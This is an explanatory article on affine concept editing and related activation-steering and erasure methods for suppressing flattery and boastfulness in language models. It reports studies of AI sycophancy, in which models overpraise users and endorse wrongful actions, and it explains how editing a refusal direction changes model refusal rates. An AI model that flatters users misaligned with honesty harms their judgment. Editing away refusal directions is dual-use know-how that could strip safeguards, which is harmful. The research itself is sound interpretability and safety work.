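# Affine concept editing: suppressing traits such as flattery and boastfulness inside a neural network

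## Traits, activations and directions

Affine concept editing (ACE) sets how strongly a language model shows a particular behaviour. A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, computing long lists of numbers to produce each token. ACE alters some of those numbers while the model runs, without changing its training or instructions. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) introduced the technique and tested it in ten models on a single behaviour, the refusal of requests. The same arithmetic would apply to flattery or boastfulness if those traits show up in the numbers in a suitable form. Separate evidence is needed to establish whether they do, and whether the edit then works as well as it does for refusal.

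### Traits as behaviour

When researchers say a language model has a trait, they mean that it is disposed to behave in a certain way, whether or not it feels anything like admiration or pride. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026), for example, treats a "persona" as such a disposition and defines each one by a plain description and a rubric for scoring replies.

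Whether praise is excessive depends on who receives it. Suppose an engineer solves an easy arithmetic problem and the model replies: "Great work! As an engineer, you likely appreciate the straightforward arithmetic here". Similar enthusiasm towards a five-year-old would be ordinary encouragement. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026), which reports that reply from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, therefore scores the praise in a reply, estimates how much the user's contribution deserved given its quality and the user's expected ability, and counts only the excess. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised the user in 12.0% of replies, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 15.1%, Qwen3 30B in 29.0% and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 32.3%. The rate also varied greatly by subject, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 41.9% on moral reasoning and 0.3% on chemistry. People differ somewhat in what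 they consider excessive. Two veteran schoolteachers who labelled replies for excessive praise reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.581 with each other (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) and an average of 0.454 with the researchers.

False agreement is easier to define, because there is a right answer to compare with. Suppose a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model replies "I think 18-12 = 5". *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) counts this as sycophantic agreement only if the model gives the correct answer, 6, under a neutral prompt, since otherwise it may simply not know the answer. In the paper's example the reply also opens with "You are brilliant", so it shows both flattery and false agreement. But a model can flatter a user while correcting the sum, or accept the wrong sum without a compliment.

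A boastful model praises itself instead of the user. Asked to repair a spreadsheet formula, it might add, "Few assistants could have found this error as quickly as I did." Researchers have studied boasting far less than flattery. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) compiled an inventory of 53 traits that includes sycophancy and hyperbole but not boasting. The nearest measurement comes from *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), which asked models to predict their own behaviour and then asked the same questions about AI agents in general. Models understated harmful behaviour when asked about themselves, which is flattering but hardly a boast.

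### Why developers want less of it

Sycophancy is the usual term for flattering users and agreeing with them too much. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* called the result "overly flattering or agreeable". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributed the problem partly to training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried the model before launch seemed to like it.

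A larger study suggests why users' approval is a poor safeguard. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared how often eleven models and human advisers endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The headline result is that the models did so 49% more often than people, a figure that makes most sense as percentage points. On general requests for advice, the human rate was 39%, and individual models were 38 to 55 points higher, according to The Decoder's reading of the paper's chart in *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the human rate was zero by construction, so a relative increase can't be calculated. The models endorsed the poster in 51% of those cases, and endorsed 47% of the actions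 in a set of statements about deception, illegality and other harms.

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. Some imagined themselves in a dilemma and read one reply; others discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight turns. Participants who received sycophantic replies rated themselves 25% to 62% more "in the right" than those who received critical replies, and were 10% to 28% less willing to make amends. They also rated the replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. Because there was no neutral condition, it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the sycophantic replies and how much from the critical ones. The experiments also varied tone separately from content, and a warm, human-like style made no significant difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. An edit that removes compliments but keeps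 the endorsement might therefore do little to reduce this harm.

### What happens inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is typically in the thousands. It then passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), processes each token's vector on its own. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

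$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The vector $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for one token. The residual stream is the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. (The equations leave out a rescaling step.) After the last layer, the model converts this total into a score for every possible next token. The residual stream at any layer is the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). If a researcher adds a vector at layer 15, every later layer receives it as part of its input.

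Neurons live inside the MLP. In its classic form the MLP computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ expands the activation into a much longer list. The function $\sigma$ then acts on each entry separately (a common choice sets negative entries to zero), and $W_2$ brings the result back to length $d$. Each entry of the long list after $\sigma$ is called a neuron. When a neuron has the value 3, the MLP adds three times a fixed vector, that neuron's column of $W_2$, to the residual stream.

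A cluster of neurons is a subset of the entries in this list, such as forty of them. A direction assigns a weight, which can be positive, negative or zero, to every entry. The amount of a direction in an activation is the sum of the activation's entries, each multiplied by its weight, with the weights scaled so that the direction has length 1.

In the MLP's hidden layer, $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately, so a single neuron can correspond to a single concept, but often it does not. Barez and colleagues describe neurons that respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, and silencing such a neuron to remove one concept disturbs the others. In the residual stream, nothing in the architecture singles out individual coordinates, so a concept may lie along any combination of them. However, *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that single coordinates carry more meaning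 than this reasoning predicts, and tentatively attributes this to the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training.

### Estimating a trait direction

The usual estimate needs only averages. Moskvoretskii and colleagues give a clear version of the recipe. They write two opposing instructions, one that elicits the trait and one that suppresses it, and have the model answer the same questions under both. A second model scores every reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard replies that fall short on either. For each remaining reply they record the residual-stream activation at a chosen layer, averaged over the tokens of the reply. They then average over all the replies with the trait, average over all those without it, and subtract:

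$$r = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

This is the difference in means, and $r$ is the trait direction. Twenty questions, each asked with five wordings of the instruction, gave a hundred replies per trait before filtering, which was enough to find this direction.

This example uses invented activations with three coordinates to show the effect of the subtraction. The activations for the two praising replies average (4, 4, 3), and those for the two plain replies average (3, 2, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives $r$ = (1, 2, 2), which has length 3. The last column shows how much of each activation lies along $r$.

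| Reply | Activation | Amount along $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Praising, first | (5, 3, 4) | 6.33 |
| Praising, second | (3, 5, 2) | 5.67 |
| Plain, first | (2, 1, 0) | 1.33 |
| Plain, second | (4, 3, 2) | 4.67 |

The weighted mix separates the praising replies from the plain ones with any cut-off between 4.67 and 5.67, whereas no single coordinate separates them. The plain replies average 3 along $r$, not 0, and affine concept editing was designed to account for this nonzero average.

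Researchers measure activations at different points in the text. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer and colleagues used one token at the end of a sentence. Marshall and colleagues used the last token of the prompt, just before the model's answer, at a layer near the middle of the network. That position suits refusal because the request largely determines the response. Praise and boasting may develop only during the reply, so a method that worked for refusal may not work for them without changes.

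The subtraction tends to cancel whatever the two sets of replies share, such as topic or language, but it keeps all their differences, including unintended ones. If the praising replies also happen to be longer, $r$ will point partly towards length. Vennemeyer and colleagues guarded against picking up specific wording by varying the compliments and adding look-alikes such as "perfectly adequate", which is worded like praise but barely praises. But their 2025 data did not separate deserved praise from excessive praise, so the resulting direction represents praise in general. Pushing a model away from it could suppress the encouragement the five-year-old deserves as well as the flattery of the engineer.

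Boasting has no established set of paired replies. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) offers a possible starting point, a pair of instructions for "narcissism" that contrasts self-importance with modesty. The instructions concern entitlement and personal needs more than claims of skill, so anyone studying boasting itself would have to rewrite them.

### The linear representation hypothesis

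The difference between any two averages is a vector, but treating that vector as meaningful relies on an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model represents a concept as a direction, so an activation's component along that direction tracks how strongly the concept is present, and adding more of the direction makes the concept more evident in the output. The strong version covers all concepts and the weak version covers some. Barez and colleagues list it among several working hypotheses that are "not yet rigorously proven".

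The strong version already has counterexamples. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and a straight line can't run from Monday through Sunday and back to Monday. The weak version is too easy to satisfy, because one favourable case is enough. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that a claim of this kind is testable only if it specifies the model, the layer, the definition of the concept and the data. Success with one concept or model does not establish that the claim holds for another. Their list of supporting cases includes sycophancy in Claude 3 Sonnet, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 2 13B, but does not include boasting.

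Much of the evidence comes from steering experiments, in which researchers add the direction and see whether the behaviour changes. Zeng and colleagues could amplify sycophancy this way in both of the models they examined. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted usable directions after only 0.22% of the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, and found that these early directions still steered the finished assistant. This suggests that the representation is stable. It also shows that steering is a loose test, because the earliest directions worked despite having a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, an angle of more than 70 degrees. A vector can change a behaviour without being the model's only representation of it, and Barez and colleagues make the same point about refusal. Steering can also fail. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of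 Language Models* (2026) starts from the finding that it "is not uniformly reliable", and hypothesises that success depends on how cleanly the two sets of activations separate.

### Four ways to reduce a trait

The GPT-4o episode illustrates the two familiar methods, prompting and retraining. Late on the Sunday after the launch, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. Prompting is quick and easy to undo, and it leaves the model unchanged. The next day the company began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours, and it later promised to refine its training. Retraining changes the model itself by adjusting its weights over many examples. The weights are the numbers in matrices such as $W_1$ and $W_2$, which stay fixed while the model is in use. Training had also caused the problem, because a reward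 meant to capture what users like made the model flatter them more.

A third method leaves the weights fixed and edits activations, using extra code to change the residual stream at one or more layers as the model runs. The simplest form, activation addition, adds a fixed multiple of the trait direction, or subtracts it to suppress the trait. Affine concept editing is another form. The operator can switch such an edit on for one request and off for the next, but needs access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed commercial model do not normally have.

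The remaining method also uses knowledge of where a trait is represented, in this case to permanently change a small number of weights. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) group it with activation editing as representation engineering. Across more than 130 papers, they found that such methods tend to control behaviour better than prompting or fine-tuning (further training on a modest set of examples), usually with little loss of general ability. They still list reliability and preserving performance among the unsolved problems. A developer can hand over edited weights to run on ordinary software, but an activation edit works only where its code runs alongside the model.

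## How affine concept editing works

In the earlier table of four replies, the plain replies averaged 3 along the trait direction and the praising replies averaged 6. Setting this amount to 0 would put every reply 3 below the plain average, as far below it as the praising average is above it. ACE can instead set the amount to 3, or to any other level measured from the plain average. Marshall and colleagues derive ACE by splitting each activation into two parts and working out what older edits do to each part.

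### Splitting an activation in two

Let $v$ be the activation at one layer for one token, and let $r = \mu_+ - \mu_-$ be the trait direction, the average with the trait minus the average without it. The part of $v$ that lies along $r$ is its projection onto $r$:

$$\mathrm{proj}_r(v) = c\,r, \qquad c = \frac{v \cdot r}{\|r\|^2}$$

The dot product $v \cdot r$ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and $\|r\|$ is the length of $r$. The number $c$ says how many copies of $r$ the activation contains. (It equals the amount along $r$, as defined earlier, divided by the length of $r$.) Subtracting the projection leaves a part $v_\perp$ that is perpendicular to $r$, so that

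$$v = v_\perp + c\,r$$

In a made-up example with two coordinates, activations average $\mu_-$ = (2, 1) for modest replies and $\mu_+$ = (5, 5) for boastful ones. Then $r$ = (3, 4), which has length 5. A token in one boastful reply has the activation $v$ = (6, 3). Its dot product with $r$ is 18 + 12 = 30, so $c$ = 30/25 = 1.2. The part of $v$ along $r$ is (3.6, 4.8), and the part perpendicular to $r$ is (2.4, −1.8). In a real model with thousands of coordinates, the perpendicular part carries nearly everything else about the token, such as its topic and grammar, and the edits in this section don't change it.

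### Activation addition and directional ablation

If $c$ measured boastfulness, an operator could reduce the trait by lowering $c$ a fixed amount or by setting it to zero. Activation addition changes it by a fixed amount $k$:

$$v' = v + k\,r$$

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes an early version called ActAdd, which it says has an advantage over prompting because an operator can vary the strength continuously, whereas a token in a prompt is either present or absent. Contrastive activation addition, the version that Marshall and colleagues compare with ACE, uses the difference in means as $r$.

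The problem is that the size of the edit doesn't depend on how much of the trait is already present. With $k$ = −1, it subtracts (3, 4) from (6, 3), giving (3, −1), and it subtracts the same (3, 4) from the activation of a reply that contains no boasting.

Directional ablation removes the part along $r$ completely:

$$v' = v - \mathrm{proj}_r(v) = v_\perp$$

Every activation then has $c$ = 0, and (6, 3) becomes (2.4, −1.8). Ablation alone cannot set $c$ to any other value. Some researchers therefore ablate first and then add a chosen multiple of $r$, which *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) calls clamping. Clamping can hold $c$ at any value, but the operator still has to know which value corresponds to a modest reply. Anyone who uses ablation alone to remove boasting is assuming that this value is 0.

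### Why zero does not mean absent

Marshall and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that assumption. Most behaviours are present to some degree when a network runs normally. Typical activations also tend to lie far from the zero vector, the point where every coordinate is 0, and nothing about that point makes it a natural default.

*Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) reports direct evidence of this offset in a range of open models. Activations sit to one side of zero, roughly as if the model had added the same vector to all of them. The researchers averaged GPT-2 XL's activations over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories separately, then checked which tokens each average most resembled. The top five tokens were the same for all three, and included "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After the researchers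 subtracted the average for general text, the fantasy vector instead resembled words like "enchanted", and the sports vector resembled words like "victorious".

The difference in means avoids this problem because the subtraction cancels the shared offset. But ablation projects $v$ itself, which still contains the offset. If the offset has a component along $r$, ablation removes that too, even from replies that never showed the trait. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, traced this effect at the last layer of several models, where activations cluster around one shared direction far from zero. The more $r$ overlapped with that direction, the more ablation altered ordinary text.

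The word "affine" refers to this issue. A linear function of the activation, such as $c$, has no constant term, so it must equal 0 at the zero vector. An affine function can include a constant, so its zero can be anywhere. The Celsius scale, similarly, has its zero at the freezing point of water rather than at absolute zero.

### Deriving the formula

ACE measures the trait from the average activation without it. The level of the trait in $v$ is

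$$\alpha(v) = \frac{(v - \mu_-)\cdot r}{\|r\|^2} = c - \alpha_0, \qquad \alpha_0 = \frac{\mu_- \cdot r}{\|r\|^2}$$

On this scale the average modest reply has level 0 and the average boastful reply has level 1. In the example $\alpha_0$ is 10/25 = 0.4, so $v$ has level 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. This means $v$ is four fifths of the way from the modest average to the boastful one, measured along $r$.

To obtain the edit, start from a general form that ablates, adds back some unknown constant multiple $a$ of $r$, and then adds the level $\alpha$ that the operator wants:

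$$v' = v - \mathrm{proj}_r(v) + a\,r + \alpha\,r$$

For the moment, assume only that $r$ points along the difference in means, and leave its length open. Marshall and colleagues impose two conditions. The edited activations should average $\mu_-$ when $\alpha$ = 0 and $\mu_+$ when $\alpha$ = 1. Comparing the parts along $r$ gives

$$a\,r = \mathrm{proj}_r(\mu_-), \qquad a\,r + r = \mathrm{proj}_r(\mu_+)$$

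The condition at $\alpha$ = 0 settles the constant, which is $\alpha_0$. Subtracting one equation from the other gives $r = \mu_+ - \mu_-$, so $r$ has to keep its full length. If someone rescaled it to length 1, setting $\alpha$ = 1 in the example would go only a fifth of the way from modest to boastful. The finished formula is

$$v' = v - \mathrm{proj}_r(v) + \mathrm{proj}_r(\mu_-) + \alpha\,r$$

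The derivation compares only the parts along $r$, but $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ differ by exactly $r$, so their parts perpendicular to $r$ are the same, (0.8, −0.6) in the example. The two conditions therefore hold in full when the operator edits the replies used to compute the averages. Replies about another subject will have a different average perpendicular to $r$, and ACE leaves that average unchanged.

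The older edits each use some of these terms:

| Edit | Formula | Trait level afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | $v + k\,r$ | $\alpha(v) + k$ |
| Directional ablation | $v - \mathrm{proj}_r(v)$ | $-\alpha_0$ |
| Clamping | $v - \mathrm{proj}_r(v) + k\,r$ | $k - \alpha_0$ |
| ACE | $v - \mathrm{proj}_r(v) + \mathrm{proj}_r(\mu_-) + \alpha\,r$ | $\alpha$ |

The table shows that ACE is, in a sense, only modestly new. Clamping with $k$ = 0.4 has exactly the same effect on the example as ACE with $\alpha$ = 0. ACE adds a way to calculate the right constant from data, so that $\alpha$ = 0 and $\alpha$ = 1 correspond to averages the researcher has measured.

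Rearranging the formula gives the version that is easiest to picture:

$$v' = v + (\alpha - \alpha(v))\,r$$

ACE is activation addition with a multiple that the code recalculates for every token. With a target of 0, an activation at level 0.8 loses 0.8 copies of $r$, and an activation already at level 0 stays as it was. The extra computation is small, a dot product and a vector addition at each token. Written with a matrix, the edit becomes

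$$v' = \left(I - \frac{r\,r^\top}{\|r\|^2}\right)v + (\alpha_0 + \alpha)\,r$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged, and $r\,r^\top$ is the grid of all products of two entries of $r$. A matrix multiplication followed by adding a constant vector is an affine map.

### Why use the difference in means?

The conditions on $\alpha$ make sense only if the difference in means is a good direction to edit. EleutherAI, the research organisation where Marshall and Belrose worked on ACE, had earlier published an argument that it is, even when the labels are imperfect. Suppose a researcher labels replies as boastful or modest, while the model uses a related concept, such as confidence. The researcher can't observe how the model computes that concept from its activations. The argument assumes that the model uses a linear predictor, a weighted sum of the activations' entries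 plus a constant, and that this predictor matches the researcher's labels better than a constant guess would.

Under those assumptions, the model's predictor must on average give boastful replies a higher score than modest ones. Otherwise, a constant guess would do at least as well under any of the usual measures of prediction error. The gap between the two average scores equals the dot product of the predictor's weights with $r$, so that dot product is positive. Moving an activation along $-r$ therefore lowers the model's own score, even though the researcher does not know the weights. No other direction has this guarantee, because moving an activation against it would raise the score of some predictor that fits the assumptions.

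This is useful for traits like boasting, where people will disagree about the labels. But it guarantees only the sign of the change, not its size. It also doesn't keep unintended differences between the two sets of replies, such as length, out of $r$.

### A boastful reply and a modest one

Now add a second activation to the example, $w$ = (1, 3), from a fairly modest reply. Its dot product with $r$ is 15, so $c$ = 0.6 and its level is 0.2. The three edits have these effects:

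| Edit | Boastful reply | Level | Modest reply | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (6, 3) | 0.8 | (1, 3) | 0.2 |
| Subtract $r$ | (3, −1) | −0.2 | (−2, −1) | −0.8 |
| Directional ablation | (2.4, −1.8) | −0.4 | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.4 |
| ACE, $\alpha$ = 0 | (3.6, −0.2) | 0 | (0.4, 2.2) | 0 |

Subtracting $r$ takes the boastful reply slightly below the modest average. If behaviour follows the level, the result would be a little more self-effacing than usual, which few users would notice. The modest reply is affected more. It falls to −0.8, and a model in that state might apologise for being bad at spreadsheets even after fixing the formula correctly. The operator could subtract a smaller multiple of $r$, but no multiple suits both replies. Subtracting $0.8r$ brings the boastful reply exactly to the modest average but takes the modest one to −0.6. A more boastful reply, at level 1.5, would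 still be at 0.5 after subtracting all of $r$.

Ablation leaves both replies at −0.4, again on the self-effacing side. That value depends entirely on where the averages lie relative to zero. If the averages had been (−2, −1) and (1, 3), the trait direction would still have been (3, 4), but ablation would have left every reply at +0.4. That would have made the average modest reply more boastful, the opposite of what the operator wanted.

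ACE at $\alpha$ = 0 puts both replies at the modest average. It can also move a reply upwards. A reply that starts at −0.3, unusually humble even for the modest group, would gain 0.3 copies of $r$. An operator who wants to remove boasting without changing humility would need another rule, because the formula adjusts both.

### Standardised control

Marshall and colleagues call a steering method standardised if a given setting produces the same degree of the behaviour for every prompt. They also require the behaviour to be present at a setting of 1 and absent at 0. Activation addition doesn't meet these requirements because its result depends on each activation's initial value. Directional ablation comes closer, but it has only one setting.

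The definition concerns behaviour, but the algebra guarantees only that every edited activation has exactly the chosen level along $r$ at the chosen layer. The remaining layers also process the activation's components orthogonal to $r$, so two activations at the same level can lead to different amounts of boasting.

Experiments with activation addition suggest that this concern is real. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that adding a vector increased the target behaviour on average, but 29% to 43% of samples shifted in the opposite direction. On the six datasets where steering worked least well, about half of the samples did so. More of the direction therefore does not always produce more of the behaviour. Either the effect reverses once the level gets too high, or the response depends on the rest of the activation. Resetting the level might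 prevent overshooting, but it would not help where the response depends on the rest of the activation.

An operator who wants to adjust several traits also needs strength settings that are comparable across them. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) points out that with activation addition, the same setting may move one trait about twice as far as another. If the operator rescales a group of vectors together, including sycophancy in the group changes how strongly wealth-seeking is steered. The paper instead proposes finding the range of strengths over which behaviour responds for each trait, and fitting that trait's scale to the range. For a trait concerning power, the response peaked at a strength of about 0.5 and then declined, so raising the original setting further would have weakened the effect. ACE takes its units from average activations, which are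 easier to obtain than a full response curve but don't show where the curve flattens or turns back.

Marshall and colleagues say that a non-standardised method may be preferable when the goal is to bias a model towards a behaviour without fully controlling it. This probably applies to praise. A model with reasonable judgement will already start with more praise for the five-year-old in the earlier example than for the engineer, and setting both levels to 0 removes that difference. Subtracting $0.5r$ in both cases lowers the praise and preserves the difference, but it may make the reply to the engineer rather cold.

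There is also a middle course. Dang and Ngo write the reset with a strength $s$, which for a target level of 0 amounts to

$$v' = v - s\,\alpha(v)\,r$$

With $s$ = 1, this is ACE at $\alpha$ = 0. With $s$ = 0.5, the boastful reply in the example goes from 0.8 to 0.4 and the modest one from 0.2 to 0.1, so the larger excess gets the larger correction and their order stays the same. Full control makes more sense for a behaviour that should almost never occur, and perhaps for boasting, since few requests seem to call for it. But users sometimes need a frank statement of what the model does well, and an edit to self-praise could suppress that too.

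### Tests on refusal

Marshall and colleagues tested refusal in ten open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, including Llama 3 70B. They varied $\alpha$ and measured how often each model refused two kinds of request: those it would normally refuse and those it would normally answer. A perfectly standardised method would give the same refusal rate for both kinds at every value of $\alpha$. Llama 3 70B Instruct judged whether each reply was a refusal, answering yes or no after seeing five worked examples.

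The researchers edited every token's activation at the output of a single layer, so no later layer received the unedited activations. They chose a layer near the middle of each network based on the results. Edits at poorly chosen layers either had no effect or made the model produce nonsense. Selecting a layer this way is reasonable for a first demonstration, but the results show how well ACE works at a favourable layer, and another team might choose a different one.

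ACE gave more standardised control than activation addition, even in models where no method fully controlled refusal. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, edited at layer 15, the refusal rates for the two kinds of request nearly coincided, but at settings of about −0.5 and 1.5 instead of the intended 0 and 1. Placing an activation at the non-refusing average therefore did not reliably stop refusal, and the operator had to move it past that average by about half the distance between the two averages. Marshall and colleagues suggest that the estimated directions may be flawed or that removing the part along $r$ does not fully erase the concept. They also tried LEACE, a more sophisticated erasure method, but it did not improve the results and often made them worse.

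Ablation left both replies in the worked example at −0.4, which looked like an error but is close to the level that worked best for refusal in Llama 3 8B, about −0.5. In some models, ablation may happen to produce a level close to a useful one, which could be part of why it often succeeds in practice. For a trait like boasting, the operator would have to find the best level by experiment rather than assume it is 0.

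ACE's advantage over ablation was clearest in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the text forward from token to token instead of using attention to look back as a transformer does. Ablation reduced its output to strings of unrelated characters, while ACE at $\alpha$ = 0 gave coherent text. Marshall and colleagues inspected the activations and found that ablation was a much stronger intervention in this model than in Llama 2, as one would expect if zero lay far from both averages along $r$. However, they illustrate the contrast with a single request, which shows that the constant can matter a great deal but not how often it does.

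*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) later reported more mixed results from comparing ACE with directional ablation and three forms of activation addition on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its version of ACE always returned activations to the trait-absent average, with no way to adjust the strength. On refusal, ACE and ablation each achieved more than half of the possible change in every model except Gemma. On demographic bias, every method achieved less than 20% of the possible improvement. Results on hallucination, where a model makes things up, were inconsistent.

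Siu and colleagues also divided each method's gain on the target by its unintended effects elsewhere. ACE had a higher ratio than ablation for refusal (7.91 to 6.70 on Llama and 9.68 to 4.62 on Qwen), but a lower one for bias on all three models. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the constant term, because they applied ablation throughout the network and ACE at one layer. Still, it gives no reason to expect an advantage on refusal to carry over to other behaviours.

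The ten-model tests did not cover any personality traits. Siu and colleagues measured sycophancy only as a side effect of edits aimed at something else. Refusal is also an unusually convenient target, because it is often decided in the first few words of a reply and a judge can answer yes or no. Excessive praise varies by degree, and the two schoolteachers who labelled it agreed only moderately.

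The nearest evidence on suppressing a quality that runs through a whole text is discouraging. Dang and Ngo applied ablation to directions for happiness, sadness, anger and fear. At normal strength, the judged emotion changed by an average of 2.9 points. At triple strength, their improved form of ablation removed 60% of the words associated with an emotion but lowered the judged emotion by only 19 points, and it rewrote more than half of the answers to unrelated questions. Their setting was less favourable because they edited only the last layer, where a change can alter the choice of the next token but can't affect any further processing. An edit in the middle of the network might do better. A flattering reply could likewise lose "brilliant" and "great work" but remain just as admiring in tone.

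## Which affine map disturbs the model least

Some affine maps remove information about a trait while changing activations less on average than directional ablation and ACE do. A smaller change ought to leave more of the model's other behaviour intact. Work on concept erasure, much of it aimed at stopping classifiers from using a person's gender or race, has identified the smallest edit of this kind exactly.

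### What linear erasure guarantees

Erasing a concept linearly means changing the activations so that no linear predictor can recover it. Let the label $Z$ be 1 for a boastful reply and 0 for a modest one, and let $X$ be an activation drawn at random from such replies. A linear predictor outputs a weighted sum of the entries of $X$ plus a constant. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) say that $X$ linearly guards $Z$ if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. A loss is a penalty for wrong predictions, and it is convex if the penalty for the average of two predictions is never larger than the average of their penalties. The standard losses for training classifiers are convex.

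This condition is equivalent to a simpler one, zero covariance between the label and every entry of the activation. Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be above their averages together. For a yes-or-no label, EleutherAI showed that

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X, Z) = p(1-p)\,r$$

where $p$ is the share of boastful replies in the data. As long as the data contain both kinds of reply, the covariance is zero only when $r$ is zero, which means that the two groups have the same average activation.

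If each entry has the same average in both groups, so does any weighted sum of the entries. Because the loss is convex, replacing each prediction with the average prediction for its group cannot raise the expected loss. The two group averages are equal, so this replacement gives a constant prediction. Therefore no linear predictor can have a lower expected loss than the best constant.

Now suppose the averages differ. Take logistic regression, a common linear classifier, and start it from the best constant guess, which assigns every reply a probability $p$ of being boastful. The slope of its loss with respect to the weights is

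$$\mathbb{E}[(p - Z)X] = -\mathrm{Cov}(X, Z)$$

This is not zero, so shifting the weights slightly towards $r$ lowers the loss, and the classifier beats the constant guess.

The guarantee is limited. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that even when both groups have the same average on a linear score, the way the score ranks replies can still carry information about the trait. Suppose a score gives four boastful replies the values 1, 1, 1 and −3, and gives four modest replies 0 each. Both groups average 0, yet a cut-off at 0.5 classifies seven of the eight replies correctly. An MLP neuron can apply such a cut-off, because the function $\sigma$ can set everything below a threshold to zero. Later layers may therefore recover a trait that no linear predictor could find at the edited layer.

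Averages that are equal over a whole dataset can still differ within parts of it. For example, overpraise in Claude Sonnet 4.6 was common in moral reasoning and almost absent in chemistry. An eraser fitted to all subjects together could leave praise linearly detectable within moral reasoning. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore also considers the stricter condition of erasure within each category of the task.

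### The smallest edit that erases

Many maps satisfy the basic condition. Sending every activation to zero would do it, and would also destroy everything else. Belrose and colleagues look for the affine map that erases the label while changing activations as little as possible:

$$\min_{P,\,b}\ \mathbb{E}\,\|PX + b - X\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Cov}(PX + b,\ Z) = 0$$

The quantity to minimise is the squared length of the change, averaged over all activations. The solution, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), is

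$$v' = v - W^{+}\,\Pi\,W\,(v - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all the activations, boastful and modest together.

The matrix $W$ whitens the activations. Raw activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, and their coordinates are often correlated. Whitening rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction. The matrix $\Pi$ then extracts the part of the whitened activation that correlates with the label, and $W^{+}$ maps that part back to the original space, where LEACE subtracts it from the original activation.

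For a single yes-or-no trait, a short derivation shows what the whitening does. The constraint says that the map must send $r$ to zero. Any movement perpendicular to $r$ would add to the cost without helping to meet this constraint, so the best edit has the form

$$v' = v - \beta(v)\,r, \qquad \beta(v) = w \cdot (v - \mu), \qquad w \cdot r = 1$$

The vector $w$ determines how the edit measures the trait. The cost is $\|r\|^2$ times the variance of $\beta$, and the choice of $w$ that makes this variance smallest is

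$$w = \frac{\Sigma^{-1} r}{r^\top \Sigma^{-1} r}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the grid of covariances between every pair of coordinates. (The formula assumes that activations vary in every direction, so that $\Sigma$ has an inverse.)

LEACE therefore moves activations along the same direction as ACE but calculates how far to move them differently. ACE weights each coordinate according to $r$ alone, while LEACE also uses the spread of the activations, giving less weight to directions in which they vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the trait. EleutherAI's earlier argument for the difference in means concerns the direction of movement, so it applies to both methods.

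Belrose and colleagues also prove that the same map is optimal when change is measured by any squared length that comes from an inner product. This includes ordinary squared distance and measures that weight some directions more heavily than others.

### A numerical example

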